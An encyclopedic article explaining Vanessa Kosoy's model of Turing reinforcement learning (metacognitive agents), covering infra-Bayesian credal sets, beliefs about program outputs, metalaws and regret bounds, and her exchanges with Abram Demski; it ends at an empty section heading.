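# Turing reinforcement learning: Vanessa Kosoy's model of an agent with an external computer

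## The problem the model addresses and the theory it builds on

Turing reinforcement learning is a mathematical model of an agent that learns both by acting in the world and seeing what happens, and by running programs on a computer and seeing what they output. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed it in September 2019. Since 2023 she has called it "metacognitive agents". The model concerns agents with limited computing power, which includes all real agents. Such an agent can have the exact formula for a quantity and still not know its value, because the calculation takes too long. Kosoy wants a theory of how the agent should form beliefs about calculations it has not done, decide which of them are worth doing, and act better as a result.

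### Ideal agents and affordable ones

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation, which carries a reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. The agent does not know in advance how the world responds to its actions, so it starts with a collection of hypotheses and a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence. The agent then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it receives observations.

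AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, takes this recipe to its limit. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, call it "the first formal and sound definition of universal artificial intelligence". Its prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, covers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight, a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some programs in the prior never halt and no general procedure can tell which.

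Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and describes the problems with trying to make it computationally tractable. Capping the resources of the programs in the prior typically gives an agent that is computable but would take unreasonably long to run. Efficient algorithms do exist for small Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a modest number of states where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. But the priors these algorithms use cannot describe anything as rich as the real world and usually have no preference for simplicity, and the algorithms work only if every action is reversible.

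Kosoy's 2019 proposal addresses another limitation of ordinary reinforcement learners. Their designer allots computing resources in advance, since a hypothesis is either in the prior or not. Suppose the tides in a harbour follow the output of a program that takes an hour to run. An ordinary learner either includes that program in its prior and has to spend computing time on it at every update, or leaves it out and never discovers the connection. An agent with a computer attached can hold the hypothesis "the tides follow this program", which takes little computation, and put off running the program until it needs to predict the tide for an arriving ship.

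### Origin and names

Kosoy proposed the idea of an agent with a computer in a comment on "Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?", a 2019 forum post by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents. Demski argued that an agent can learn a good deal by reasoning about situations before it meets them. Kosoy replied that she would rather ask what an agent can provably achieve than speculate about what goes on inside it, and she offered her model as a way of capturing what Demski had in mind. She credited the discussion with inspiring the idea, called it "rather half-baked" and said she had not worked out the details.

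Kosoy first abbreviated the idea as "CSRL". On 19 September 2019 she edited the comment to read "TRL", for Turing reinforcement learning. She said she chose the new name because the model plugs a reinforcement learner into a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a programmable computer, and because it is related to Neural Turing Machines, which are neural networks with an external memory.

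The theory on which the model now rests came almost a year later. In August 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, presented infra-Bayesianism, which replaced Kosoy's scattered earlier posts on "incomplete models". So the 2019 comment speaks of incomplete hypotheses but has none of the later machinery. (The 2020 posts are hard going, and their notation is obsolete. A note at the top now sends newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence that Gelb began in May 2025.)

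Kosoy renamed the model a second time in 2023 because she had come to think "RL" was too strong a term. Reinforcement learning theory normally assumes an environment without traps, which are irreversible transitions after which the agent can no longer recover the lost reward. She wanted to use the model for environments with traps.

### Why anyone would want such a theory

The model is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Kosoy set out in 2018 and revised in 2023. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy hopes researchers could use this theory to define a mathematical model and prove that a particular AI design is aligned within it, so that the design's safety would depend on whether the model's assumptions hold. She compares this to cryptography, where engineers can use a security proof to identify which assumptions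 to check, even though the proof can't stop anyone from using their birthday as a password. Where researchers can't obtain a full proof, she would accept precise and well-supported conjectures.

Kosoy's argument for studying something as abstract as beliefs about programs applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. She argues that an AI without that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, while an AI that has it without anyone knowing why is probably misaligned. The claim about misalignment depends on her unproven premise that alignment is a small target, and that any sizeable gap in understanding is likely to make one miss it. Even sympathetic readers disagree about the programme. In later reviews of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* on the forum LessWrong, one reader called it underrated, and another liked its aesthetics but thought that safety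 work in the setting of AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

### Regret

Learning theory judges an ignorant agent by comparing it with an informed one. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) puts a bird in front of three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. Say the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, with one seed at a time. Over a thousand steps, a bird that knew them would stay on the best lever and collect 800 seeds on average. A bird that tries each lever fifty times and then settles on the right one gives up 15 seeds on the middling lever and 25 on the worst, so its regret is 40. In general, the regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

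Reg(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − E[U | π, μ],

where U is the total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less.

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret that holds in every environment on the agent's list. If the limit grows more slowly than time, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and we can say the agent learns. Averaging regret over the prior gives the Bayesian regret. A small Bayesian regret also limits the regret for each hypothesis, because if the Bayesian regret is ε, a hypothesis with prior probability p can have regret of at most ε/p.

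AIXI is by definition optimal on average over its prior, but it satisfies no regret bound over all computable environments, because some of them contain traps. Kosoy thinks optimality on average is not enough, because an agent acts in only one universe, and a high average over possible universes does not by itself explain why the agent would do well in this one.

### Why the truth is not on the list

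All of this assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which learning theorists call the realizable setting. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) states the condition as a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. Under this condition, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, at least for what it will see under the policy it is following.

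Without it, the agent may or may not do well. Gelb's example is a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the learner uses Bayes' rule to predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but does as well as any fixed bias could. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. The predicted probability of heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, just before a run of tails twice as long, and falls to about 1/3 by the end of a long run of tails.

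A limited agent cannot avoid this problem by choosing its hypotheses more carefully. To use a hypothesis, the agent has to work out what it predicts, so every hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents with more computing power, so none of these hypotheses can fully describe it. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gave a second argument for the same conclusion: nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own behaviour, because the agent might hear the prediction and do the opposite. In the abstract of a later talk, *Nonrealizable learning theory via imprecise probabilities*, Kosoy extends this conclusion to almost every real-world phenomenon outside toy problems.

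A reader of Gelb's post objected that being unable to simulate something does not always mean being unable to learn it. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and lines, and it is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both functions are intractable to compute in general. But a learner can tell which one it is by asking for the value on a network of n points with every pair joined, which is n in the first case and 1 in the second. Kosoy granted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She replied that, outside contrived examples, feasibly learnable classes of hypotheses rarely contain members that are infeasible to evaluate, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class that included an exact description of the universe. This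 is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but it seems very likely to be right.

An agent with a computer faces nonrealizability even if the physical world is simple. The full truth about what programs output is uncomputable, so no hypothesis the agent could work with describes all of it.

### Incomplete hypotheses and Murphy

Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. Her usual example is an infinite string of bits about which the agent suspects only that every even-numbered bit is zero. This hypothesis can be true even if the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute, or no computable pattern at all. Ordinary probability cannot express it well, because a prior over all the distributions that fit the hypothesis averages out to a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Kosoy told Filan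 that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

An incomplete hypothesis keeps the whole set of distributions instead of averaging them. The set is a credal set if it is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Convexity is a natural requirement because an agent that considers two distributions possible, and has no view on which is more likely, has no grounds for ruling out a coin toss between them. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

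An infra-Bayesian agent rates each option by its lowest expected value over the set of distributions and takes the option with the highest rating. For example, the agent might have to choose between a gamble that pays $10 if the event happens and a certain $3.50. The gamble's expected value is between $3.00 and $4.50, so the agent rates it at $3.00 and takes the certain money. An agent that used only the midpoint probability, 0.375, would value the gamble at $3.75 and take it. Infra-Bayesians use the name "Murphy" for the imagined adversary who picks the worst distribution in the set.

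*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which this caution is useful. There are two yes-or-no questions, with all four pairs of answers equally likely. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which question to ask. The player may bet yes, bet no or decline; a correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Under any such distribution, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half for the question asked, so Bob expects to gain at least five cents and bets. But Omega foresees how Bob would answer each question and asks one he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 47.5 cents a round (¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that allows for every way Omega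 might choose. For each way of betting, the set contains a distribution under which she expects to lose money. She declines because declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set.

If Omega is harmless, Ingrid's caution means she misses out on winnings. If Omega had picked questions by tossing a coin, Bob would have made his five cents a round and Ingrid nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism is limited, however, because Murphy controls only what a hypothesis leaves open, and the agent normally holds many hypotheses, each with its own credal set, and has an ordinary prior over them. One hypothesis may be that Omega chooses at random, and an agent patient enough to test it can learn to bet.

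Kosoy and Appel generalised credal sets because an agent that updates each distribution in the set separately can lose its reason for following its earlier plan. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, always saying "tails" guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. But if the agent sees heads and updates each distribution separately, either word could earn 1 or 0, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". Kosoy and Appel propose storing, with each distribution, the reward the agent expected in the branches that did not occur. The updated agent then agrees with its earlier plan.

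### Laws

The bits in Kosoy's example do not depend on what anyone does, but in reinforcement learning the course of events depends on the agent's policy. A hypothesis therefore has to be a function that takes a policy and returns a credal set over the histories that may follow. Kosoy calls such a function a law. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light with probability 1/12 in one environment and with certainty in another, and the agent cannot rule out either environment or any mixture of them. For a policy that begins by pressing the button, the law returns a credal set in which the probability of light takes every value from 1/12 to 1. Describing the hypothesis as a set of environments instead would include redundant detail, because adding an environment to the set can leave the possible results of every policy unchanged, so two different sets can represent the same hypothesis.

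The usual notion of regret extends to laws, with worst-case expected reward in place of expected reward. Let V(π, Λ) be the lowest expected reward among the distributions that the law Λ returns for the policy π. The regret of π under Λ is the highest V that any policy achieves under Λ, minus V(π, Λ). A regret bound for a class of laws applies even to worlds that the agent cannot fully describe. If the world obeys one of those laws, the agent eventually does about as well as the best policy can guarantee from that law alone, however complicated the rest of the world may be.

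## How the agent forms and uses beliefs about programs

### One cycle

Kosoy divides a metacognitive agent into a core, which is the learning algorithm, and an envelope, which is the computer it sends programs to. Through an external interface, the core takes actions in the world and receives observations. Through an internal interface, it sends programs to the envelope and receives their outputs. Running a program is treated as another kind of action, so at each step the same policy chooses both what to do in the world and what to compute.

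The envelope runs each program for a limited time. If the program has not finished by then, the core learns only that it takes longer than the limit.

The harbour whose tides may follow a program that takes an hour to run can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the tides follow the program. If they don't, it considers high and low tides equally likely at noon tomorrow. It also considers the outputs "high" and "low" equally likely, so its forecast of a high tide is 1/2. The core sends the program to the envelope, which runs it for an hour and returns "high". The forecast rises to 3/4 (½ × 1 + ½ × ½), although the agent has not looked at the sea. If the noon tide is high, the agent's probability that the tides follow the program rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

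Observations of the world are also evidence about a program's output. If the agent had seen the high tide before running anything, it would have assigned probability 3/4 to the program outputting "high".

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that the model may also fit people. Some of a person's mental life would then count as input and output through an internal interface.

### What the agent starts with

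In Kosoy's 2019 comment, the agent's prior assumes that a program gives the same answer every time it runs. Without this assumption, the agent could learn nothing from one run about the next. Kosoy also allows the prior to include some information about what programs mean, such as the rule that a program which runs another program and flips the result must output the opposite bit.

Kosoy does not think the prior can include anything as strong as proving theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, if the algorithm is to be "even weakly feasible". Peano arithmetic can prove the output of every program that halts, because a record of the run amounts to a proof. An agent whose beliefs already respected all of those theorems would therefore have no use for a computer.

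To be uncertain about outputs, the agent needs a set of alternatives to spread its belief over. Suppose there are only three programs, and each outputs 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign outputs to them, and one of the eight is correct. Kosoy calls each assignment a counterpossible world, since the false ones describe things that could not have happened under any circumstances. The set of all of them is Γ. If R is the set of programs and each outputs a single bit, then

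Γ = {0, 1}^R.

A belief about programs is a probability distribution over Γ or, in the infra-Bayesian version, a credal set or one of its generalisations. When the agent runs the first of the three programs and sees a 1, it rules out the four assignments in which that program outputs 0.

Kosoy later generalized the definition so that outputs can be richer objects than bits and Γ contains only "weakly consistent" assignments. For example, if the designer builds in the rule that the third program outputs the opposite of the first, four of the eight assignments remain. The consistency conditions have to be weak enough for learning to stay tractable, so they cannot determine the true assignment by themselves.

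### From programs to the world

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses lambda terms as its example of programs. Lambda terms are expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function and computing means substituting arguments into functions. Two terms are β-equivalent if such substitutions, made forwards or backwards, turn one into the other. For instance, "the identity function applied to y" is β-equivalent to "y". Γ is 2^(Λ×Λ), the set of all relations between terms, where Λ is the set of all lambda terms. Each point of Γ is a table with a yes or a no for every pair of terms. Most of these tables are inconsistent. For example, a table might count a as equivalent to b and b to c, but not a to c.

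The more direct way to connect such tables to the world is to let the agent's model of the world depend on them. The agent has a belief Θ over Γ and an environment for each table that Θ does not rule out. In the harbour example, the chance of high tide is 3/4 for every table where the program outputs "high" and 1/4 for the other tables.

This is straightforward if Θ is a probability distribution, because a joint distribution over two quantities always splits into a distribution over one and a conditional distribution over the other. Infradistributions, the generalised credal sets of infra-Bayesianism, do not always split this way. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs a single joint belief about outputs and events in the world, called a metalaw. Ignoring the events in the world then gives Θ.

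Kosoy thinks it might be more interesting to put all beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The construction starts with a prior ζ over possible worlds that a program can sample from, such as Solomonoff's prior. To sample from Solomonoff's prior, a program tosses coins to write a random program, runs it, and treats its output as the course of events. Some random programs get stuck, so the probabilities add up to less than one, which is why Kosoy specifies the "unnormalized" version. A machine M then samples from ζ using a table of β-equivalence. M looks up in the table whether a program produces a given output instead of running the program.

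M takes any table y in Γ, whether true or false, and produces a distribution over worlds, which Kosoy writes as Z(y). The agent's overall belief is Θ⋉Z. In the Bayesian case, this means drawing a table y from Θ and then a world from Z(y).

An agent with a quoted prior is unsure what its own prior implies. Suppose ζ mixes a thousand simulators of the harbour, each taking an hour to run. The correct forecast for tomorrow is a definite number, but it takes a thousand hours to calculate. The agent has beliefs about that number and can improve them by running a few of the simulators or finding a shortcut. It is in much the same position as someone who accepts Newton's laws but has not worked out the date of the next eclipse. The designer no longer has to specify separately how the world depends on computations, because the definition of ζ fixes that.

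### What the agent can and cannot describe exactly

No agent can learn the whole truth about Γ. If a program A always halted and correctly predicted the output of every program, someone could write a program D that runs A to predict D's own output and then outputs the opposite, so A would be wrong about D. Every hypothesis the agent can compute therefore either is wrong about some program or leaves some program's output open, which is why learning about programs is nonrealizable. Incomplete hypotheses suit this situation well. For example, "these two programs agree on every input" can be true and useful even though it leaves open what either program outputs.

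The external world is easier in one respect, because an agent with an envelope, unlike an ordinary learner, can have the hypothesis "the external world behaves according to program P" even if P would take a century to run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that "the world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior" is also a simple hypothesis in this sense. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly, and its only remaining uncertainty is about computation. But an agent that has found the right P and cannot run it can predict the world only as well as its beliefs about P allow.

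Kosoy then asked what kind of knowledge the agent gains as it runs more programs. There will always be new outputs to learn, but perhaps most of them are noise. More precisely, she asked whether there is an algorithm that can determine the output of any finite computation, given a fixed, infinite, random string of bits. If so, all the structure in computable mathematics would fit into one finite algorithm.

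Kosoy first gave a positive answer based on Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly written program halts. Its binary digits are random in a precise sense, and the first n of them determine which programs of up to n bits halt. One runs all programs side by side until the combined probability of those that have halted reaches the value given by the first n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt. Kosoy then added a correction that the procedure is guaranteed to finish only if the digits are correct. She left open the version that matters for limited agents, in which the algorithm has bounded resources and the string only has to look random to an observer with bounded resources.

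Kosoy has since conjectured, however, that for any true hypothesis about programs, there is a sharper true hypothesis that the agent could not reach just by adding finitely many observed outputs to the first. If so, mathematics would always contain more structure to discover, as well as more facts to memorise. She thinks the conjecture is very probably true but has not proved it.

### Reasoning before observing

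Kosoy's 2019 comments give an example of how an agent could learn by reasoning in advance, as Demski had suggested. In the example, part of the world behaves like a short but slow program, P1. A longer program, P2, computes the same function quickly. H1 is the hypothesis that the world follows P1, and H2 is the hypothesis that it follows P2. Both are true. H1 is simple, so the agent can learn it from few observations, but it is hard to use because the answer may arrive too late. H2 is easy to use, but the agent would need far more observations to learn it directly.

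Suppose, for illustration, that P1 has 50 bits and takes a billion steps, P2 has 1,000 bits and takes a thousand steps, and the envelope performs a million steps a second. P1 then takes about 17 minutes to run and P2 takes a millisecond. Suppose also that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to program length. This is a natural guess, because there are 2⁵⁰ programs of 50 bits and a yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half of those remaining. The agent then learns H1 from about 50 observations of the world, while learning H2 in the same way would take about 1,000.

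But the agent can learn M, the equivalence of P1 and P2, without observing the world. In its spare time, it runs both programs on about 1,000 inputs and compares the results, which takes the envelope between eleven and twelve days. Together, H1 and M guarantee the same reward as H2, but learning them takes 50 observations of the world instead of 1,000.

Kosoy thinks this story could plausibly become a rigorous criterion. Under that criterion, the agent should learn to exploit any "purely mathematical" hypothesis M together with any "physical" hypothesis H, given enough mathematical samples for the complexity of M and enough physical samples for the complexity of H. Complexity here reflects prior probability, so simpler hypotheses need fewer samples. Under an ordinary regret bound, the whole complexity of H2 would count toward the number of physical samples needed, and these may be slow, expensive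 or dangerous to collect. Under Kosoy's criterion, most of that complexity counts toward the number of mathematical samples the agent needs from the computer instead. She wants an agent to meet this criterion, but she offered no proof that any algorithm does.

The criterion counts evidence, but the agent also needs a class of hypotheses about programs that it can search efficiently. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, so no agent could find P2 by trying them one at a time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes tree automata as a starting point. A tree automaton reads an expression from its innermost parts outwards and uses only a finite number of states. With two states, true and false, it can evaluate any formula built from "and" and "or", however deeply nested.

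A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can ask what the automaton does on a particular input, and can also propose a complete guess and receive a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest correct automaton. A metacognitive agent can answer questions about particular inputs by running a program. It has to find its own counterexamples, which is often possible. If it has to predict the outputs of a series of programs, it can answer from its current guess and treat each mistake as a counterexample, so the number of mistakes also has a polynomial limit. Kosoy presents the extension from predicting outputs to planning actions as an open question.

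### Whether the agent needs logic

Demski and Kosoy disagreed about how much of this calls for formal logic. In the 2019 post, Demski compared reasoning with prediction. An agent's ultimate goal is reward, but it learns a great deal by predicting its observations, because predictions provide so much feedback. Demski argued that reasoning could provide more practice of this kind, and pictured an agent that makes up mathematical puzzles to improve its skills. Kosoy did not object to the puzzles but wanted to know exactly how they would help.

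Kosoy also anticipated the argument that the agent might need logic to prove theorems about programs it cannot run, since it will never run any program for more than a short time. She doubted that this would lead to anything tractable that a simpler approach without logic could not provide. Demski replied that the argument was instead that the agent would try out ways of reasoning on programs it could run, and so learn to judge harder cases that it could not. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit and said that Turing reinforcement learning could address it, but she still saw no need to study it with formal logic.

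The example of P1 and P2 shows how that could work. Suppose the agent can run P1 on small inputs, but P1 is too slow on large ones. If the agent has found that P2 agrees with P1 on the small inputs, it can use P2 on the large ones. It is then relying on a simple pattern continuing, as it does when it predicts the tides, without proof that the two programs still agree.

Demski also gave the example of chess. Once an agent understands the rules, Demski said, its progress should be limited by thinking time, not by how many more games it plays in the physical world. Kosoy objected that the agent needs a training sequence to learn the rules. Demski accepted this and specified that the agent would have enough experience to learn the rules but not enough to learn to play well. Kosoy's criterion fits this case, with the rules as the physical hypothesis and the facts about good play as the mathematical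 one.

Kosoy also sketched a way for programs to cooperate without proving anything about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Kosoy's version, each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input and always has a current answer ready. Execution has a small chance of stopping at every step, and when it stops, the current answers become the players' moves. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy the opponent's answer as soon as the simulation produces one. Kosoy stated, without a written proof, that if the chance of stopping is small enough, two such programs form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

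By the end, Demski and Kosoy disagreed mostly about what to study. People can estimate how likely an unproved statement of arithmetic is to be true, and Demski wanted a theory of how they do it. He admitted that the attempts so far, such as logical induction, were infeasible to run, and concluded that people must do it some other way. Kosoy was not convinced that logic has a meaningful connection to earning reward, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

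### Whether computation explains non-Bayesian changes of mind

In 2021 Kosoy and Demski argued about radical probabilism, the view that a rational change of belief need not be a Bayesian update on anything observed. Demski gave the example of someone who sleeps on a question and wakes with a different and firmer opinion, but cannot name any new evidence. Kosoy said that the way to bring radical probabilism into infra-Bayesianism was through Turing reinforcement learning. Demski disagreed, saying that the model might well deal with uncertainty about mathematics, a major reason for interest in radical probabilism, but that its agent still changes its beliefs by a fixed infra-Bayesian rule.

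Kosoy answered that a radical update is equivalent to an ordinary update on "secret evidence", and that outputs of programs are evidence of this kind. Anyone who followed only the agent's beliefs about the physical world would see them change for no visible reason. In the harbour example, the forecast rises from 1/2 to 3/4 although nothing has changed at sea.

Demski granted the equivalence but wanted a theory that did not have to specify where the secret evidence came from. Logical induction is such a theory, because it judges beliefs by whether a certain class of imagined traders could make unlimited profits by betting against them. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about trades that nobody in its environment can offer. She thought standards for belief should follow from standards for achieving goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but thought that arguments from betting had led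 to enough appealing conclusions to be worth keeping. Demski also cared about the answer because people's preferences change as they deliberate, and an AI that learns those preferences should not treat every such change as an error. Kosoy was sceptical, and found it fairly easy to imagine that her own preferences were fixed apart from how she discounts the future.

Kosoy and Demski came closer to agreeing on whether her model could at least imitate the kind of agent Demski had in mind. Demski proposed a hypothesis whose only content was "trust computation X", where X calculates what such an agent would think, and asked whether this would always be possible. Kosoy was "pretty sure" that it would, but conceded that an agent whose hypotheses were all opaque in this way would need too many samples and too much computation. She suggested using opaque programs as components of hypotheses that also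 have some explicit structure.

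## What performance could be guaranteed

Regret measures how much worse an agent does than a rival who already knows the true hypothesis. When the agent has a computer, regret also depends on what the rival knows about programs. No real agent could match a rival who knows every program's output without running anything, and a rival with no computer would be too easy to match. Kosoy uses a rival who knows the true hypothesis but still has to run programs to find out what the hypothesis doesn't specify.

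### Metalaws

Kosoy writes a metalaw as

Λ: Π → □(Γ × (A×O)^ω).

Λ is a function that takes a policy from the set Π of all policies and returns a credal set. The box □ stands for "the credal sets over", and the brackets contain pairs of a counterpossible world from Γ and a history. A history is an infinite sequence (hence the ω) of actions from A and observations from O. Each action and observation has an external part and an internal part, one for each interface.

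Regret against a metalaw is defined like regret against a law, except that the policies compared include those that run programs.

Kosoy considers two ways of turning a metalaw into an ordinary law, and neither gives the right standard. The reason for trying is that the core and the envelope together make up one machine, which acts in the world like any other agent, so a regret bound for ordinary laws might have been enough.

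The first, Λ?, forgets the programs. It drops the table of outputs and everything that passes through the internal interface, which leaves a credal set over external histories. The second, Λ!, assumes that all outputs are known. It conditions Λ on the true table, written τ*, and then drops the internal interface. (To condition a credal set on an event, Kosoy keeps only the distributions that give the event the highest probability, and updates each of those in the usual way.)

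A hypothetical bet shows the difference. The agent guesses the output bit of a program it knows nothing about, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Running the program first reduces its reward by c. Under Λ? the bit could be either value, so the best guarantee is ½ on average, which the agent gets by tossing a coin. Under Λ the rival can run the program and secure 1 − c, which is better than tossing a coin if c is less than ½. Under Λ! the rival knows the bit and gets 1.

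Suppose c is 0.1 and the agent plays a thousand rounds, each with a different program:

| | Λ? | Λ | Λ! |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the best policy | 500 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Regret of an agent that always tosses a coin | 0 | 400 | 500 |
| Regret of an agent that always runs the program | −400 | 0 | 100 |

The coin-tosser is already perfect by the standard of Λ?, but even the agent that runs every program loses 0.1 a round forever when judged by Λ!. If the programs take too long for the envelope, that agent unavoidably loses ½ a round. Kosoy claims more generally that learning Λ? is typically no harder than learning Λ but is a much weaker requirement, while learning Λ! is typically infeasible and leads back to agents like AIXI.

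The best policy under Λ also earns more reward when Λ specifies more about what programs output. If Λ implies that all thousand programs have the same output, that policy runs one of them and collects 999.9. An agent with low regret against Λ must therefore discover and use this pattern, so the guarantee covers mathematical knowledge to the extent that it earns reward.

Kosoy calls all this "sort of obvious" and gives no formal proof. She adds that a reduction to ordinary laws does exist in principle, because a very general theorem of infra-Bayesianism shows that performance requirements can be represented as laws if the laws can use generalised credal sets. But these laws would be so peculiar in form that nobody could guess them without starting from metacognitive agents.

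### The regret bounds that exist

In 2019 Kosoy expected that general regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses would show that her agent does better than an ordinary learner with the same resources. She and others have since proved several such bounds, but for agents without an external computer.

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, like that of Gelb's bird, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and no choice affects later rounds. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. It proves that, for a class of these problems with a linear structure, regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on regret per round therefore shrinks roughly tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The paper left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve this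 bound and whether the result extends to reinforcement learning.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) took up the extension in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They let an "action" be a whole policy for one episode, which covers reinforcement learning as long as the world resets after each episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, their regret bound is H√(S³AT), again up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). One of their motivating examples is a household robot that can describe the movement of objects with fixed probabilities but the behaviour of people only with a set of distributions.

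An agent with low regret on every hypothesis will also exploit a harmless environment, as Ingrid could learn to do with a harmless Omega. Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses may be true of an environment at once, and that the agent's average reward will be comparable to or better than the highest reward that any of them guarantees. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

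The first efficient algorithm came in October 2026. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, proved a √T bound for a learner that runs in polynomial time. In their setting the arms form a ball, the outcomes form another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has learned to expect. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far from the ellipsoid count for less as threats, and plays the arm with the best score. If the average of what it then sees strays too far from the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It has to do this only about log T times. (The authors had proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T when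 given their notes.)

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. In most of the hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where finding the best arm is easy given the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard. An agent with an envelope has more to learn than a bandit player, so there is little reason to expect efficient algorithms for it without a careful choice of hypotheses.

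A second line of work looks for hypotheses that are both rich and easy to learn. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives algorithms that predict the next symbol of a deterministic sequence. One uses LZ77, a standard compression method that cuts a sequence into pieces, copying each from earlier in the sequence where possible. The algorithm finds all earlier occurrences of the current piece and predicts the symbol that followed most often. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the algorithm makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes on a sequence of length n that LZ77 cuts into m pieces.

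An example is the Fibonacci word, which is built from strings that each join the two before them (0, 01, 010, 01001 and so on). Its first million symbols compress to about thirty pieces, so the algorithm makes at most about 630 mistakes on them. The algorithm is fast because it works directly on the compressed sequence. But the predictor earns no reward, takes no actions and cannot choose a program to run. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) study the same setting. Kosoy plans to generalise the results to reinforcement learning with credal sets and then to metacognitive agents. Nobody seems to have proved a regret bound against a metalaw yet.

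A limit on regret bounds would also apply to such a result. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game where the agent must enter a password of n binary digits, a wrong attempt sends it back to the start, and only the right password earns a reward. The game has no traps. It takes about n bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password needs about n steps to enter it. But an agent that has to learn the password needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, so no regret bound can depend only modestly on the complexity of the world and the number of steps needed to get around in it. This is a problem for Kosoy's hope that an agent could learn any physical hypothesis from a number of samples suited to the hypothesis's complexity. A precise version of that claim would have to exclude password games or measure complexity differently.

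The other limit, which Kosoy has conceded, is that an infra-Bayesian agent could satisfy a regret bound and still occasionally do something foolish, such as touch a hot stove. Kosoy argues that a natural algorithm would pick a hypothesis that seems plausible on the evidence so far and follow the best policy for it, so the agent would touch the stove only if that were the best policy under some plausible hypothesis. This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour from such algorithms, but the regret bound does not guarantee it.

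### Comparison with logical induction

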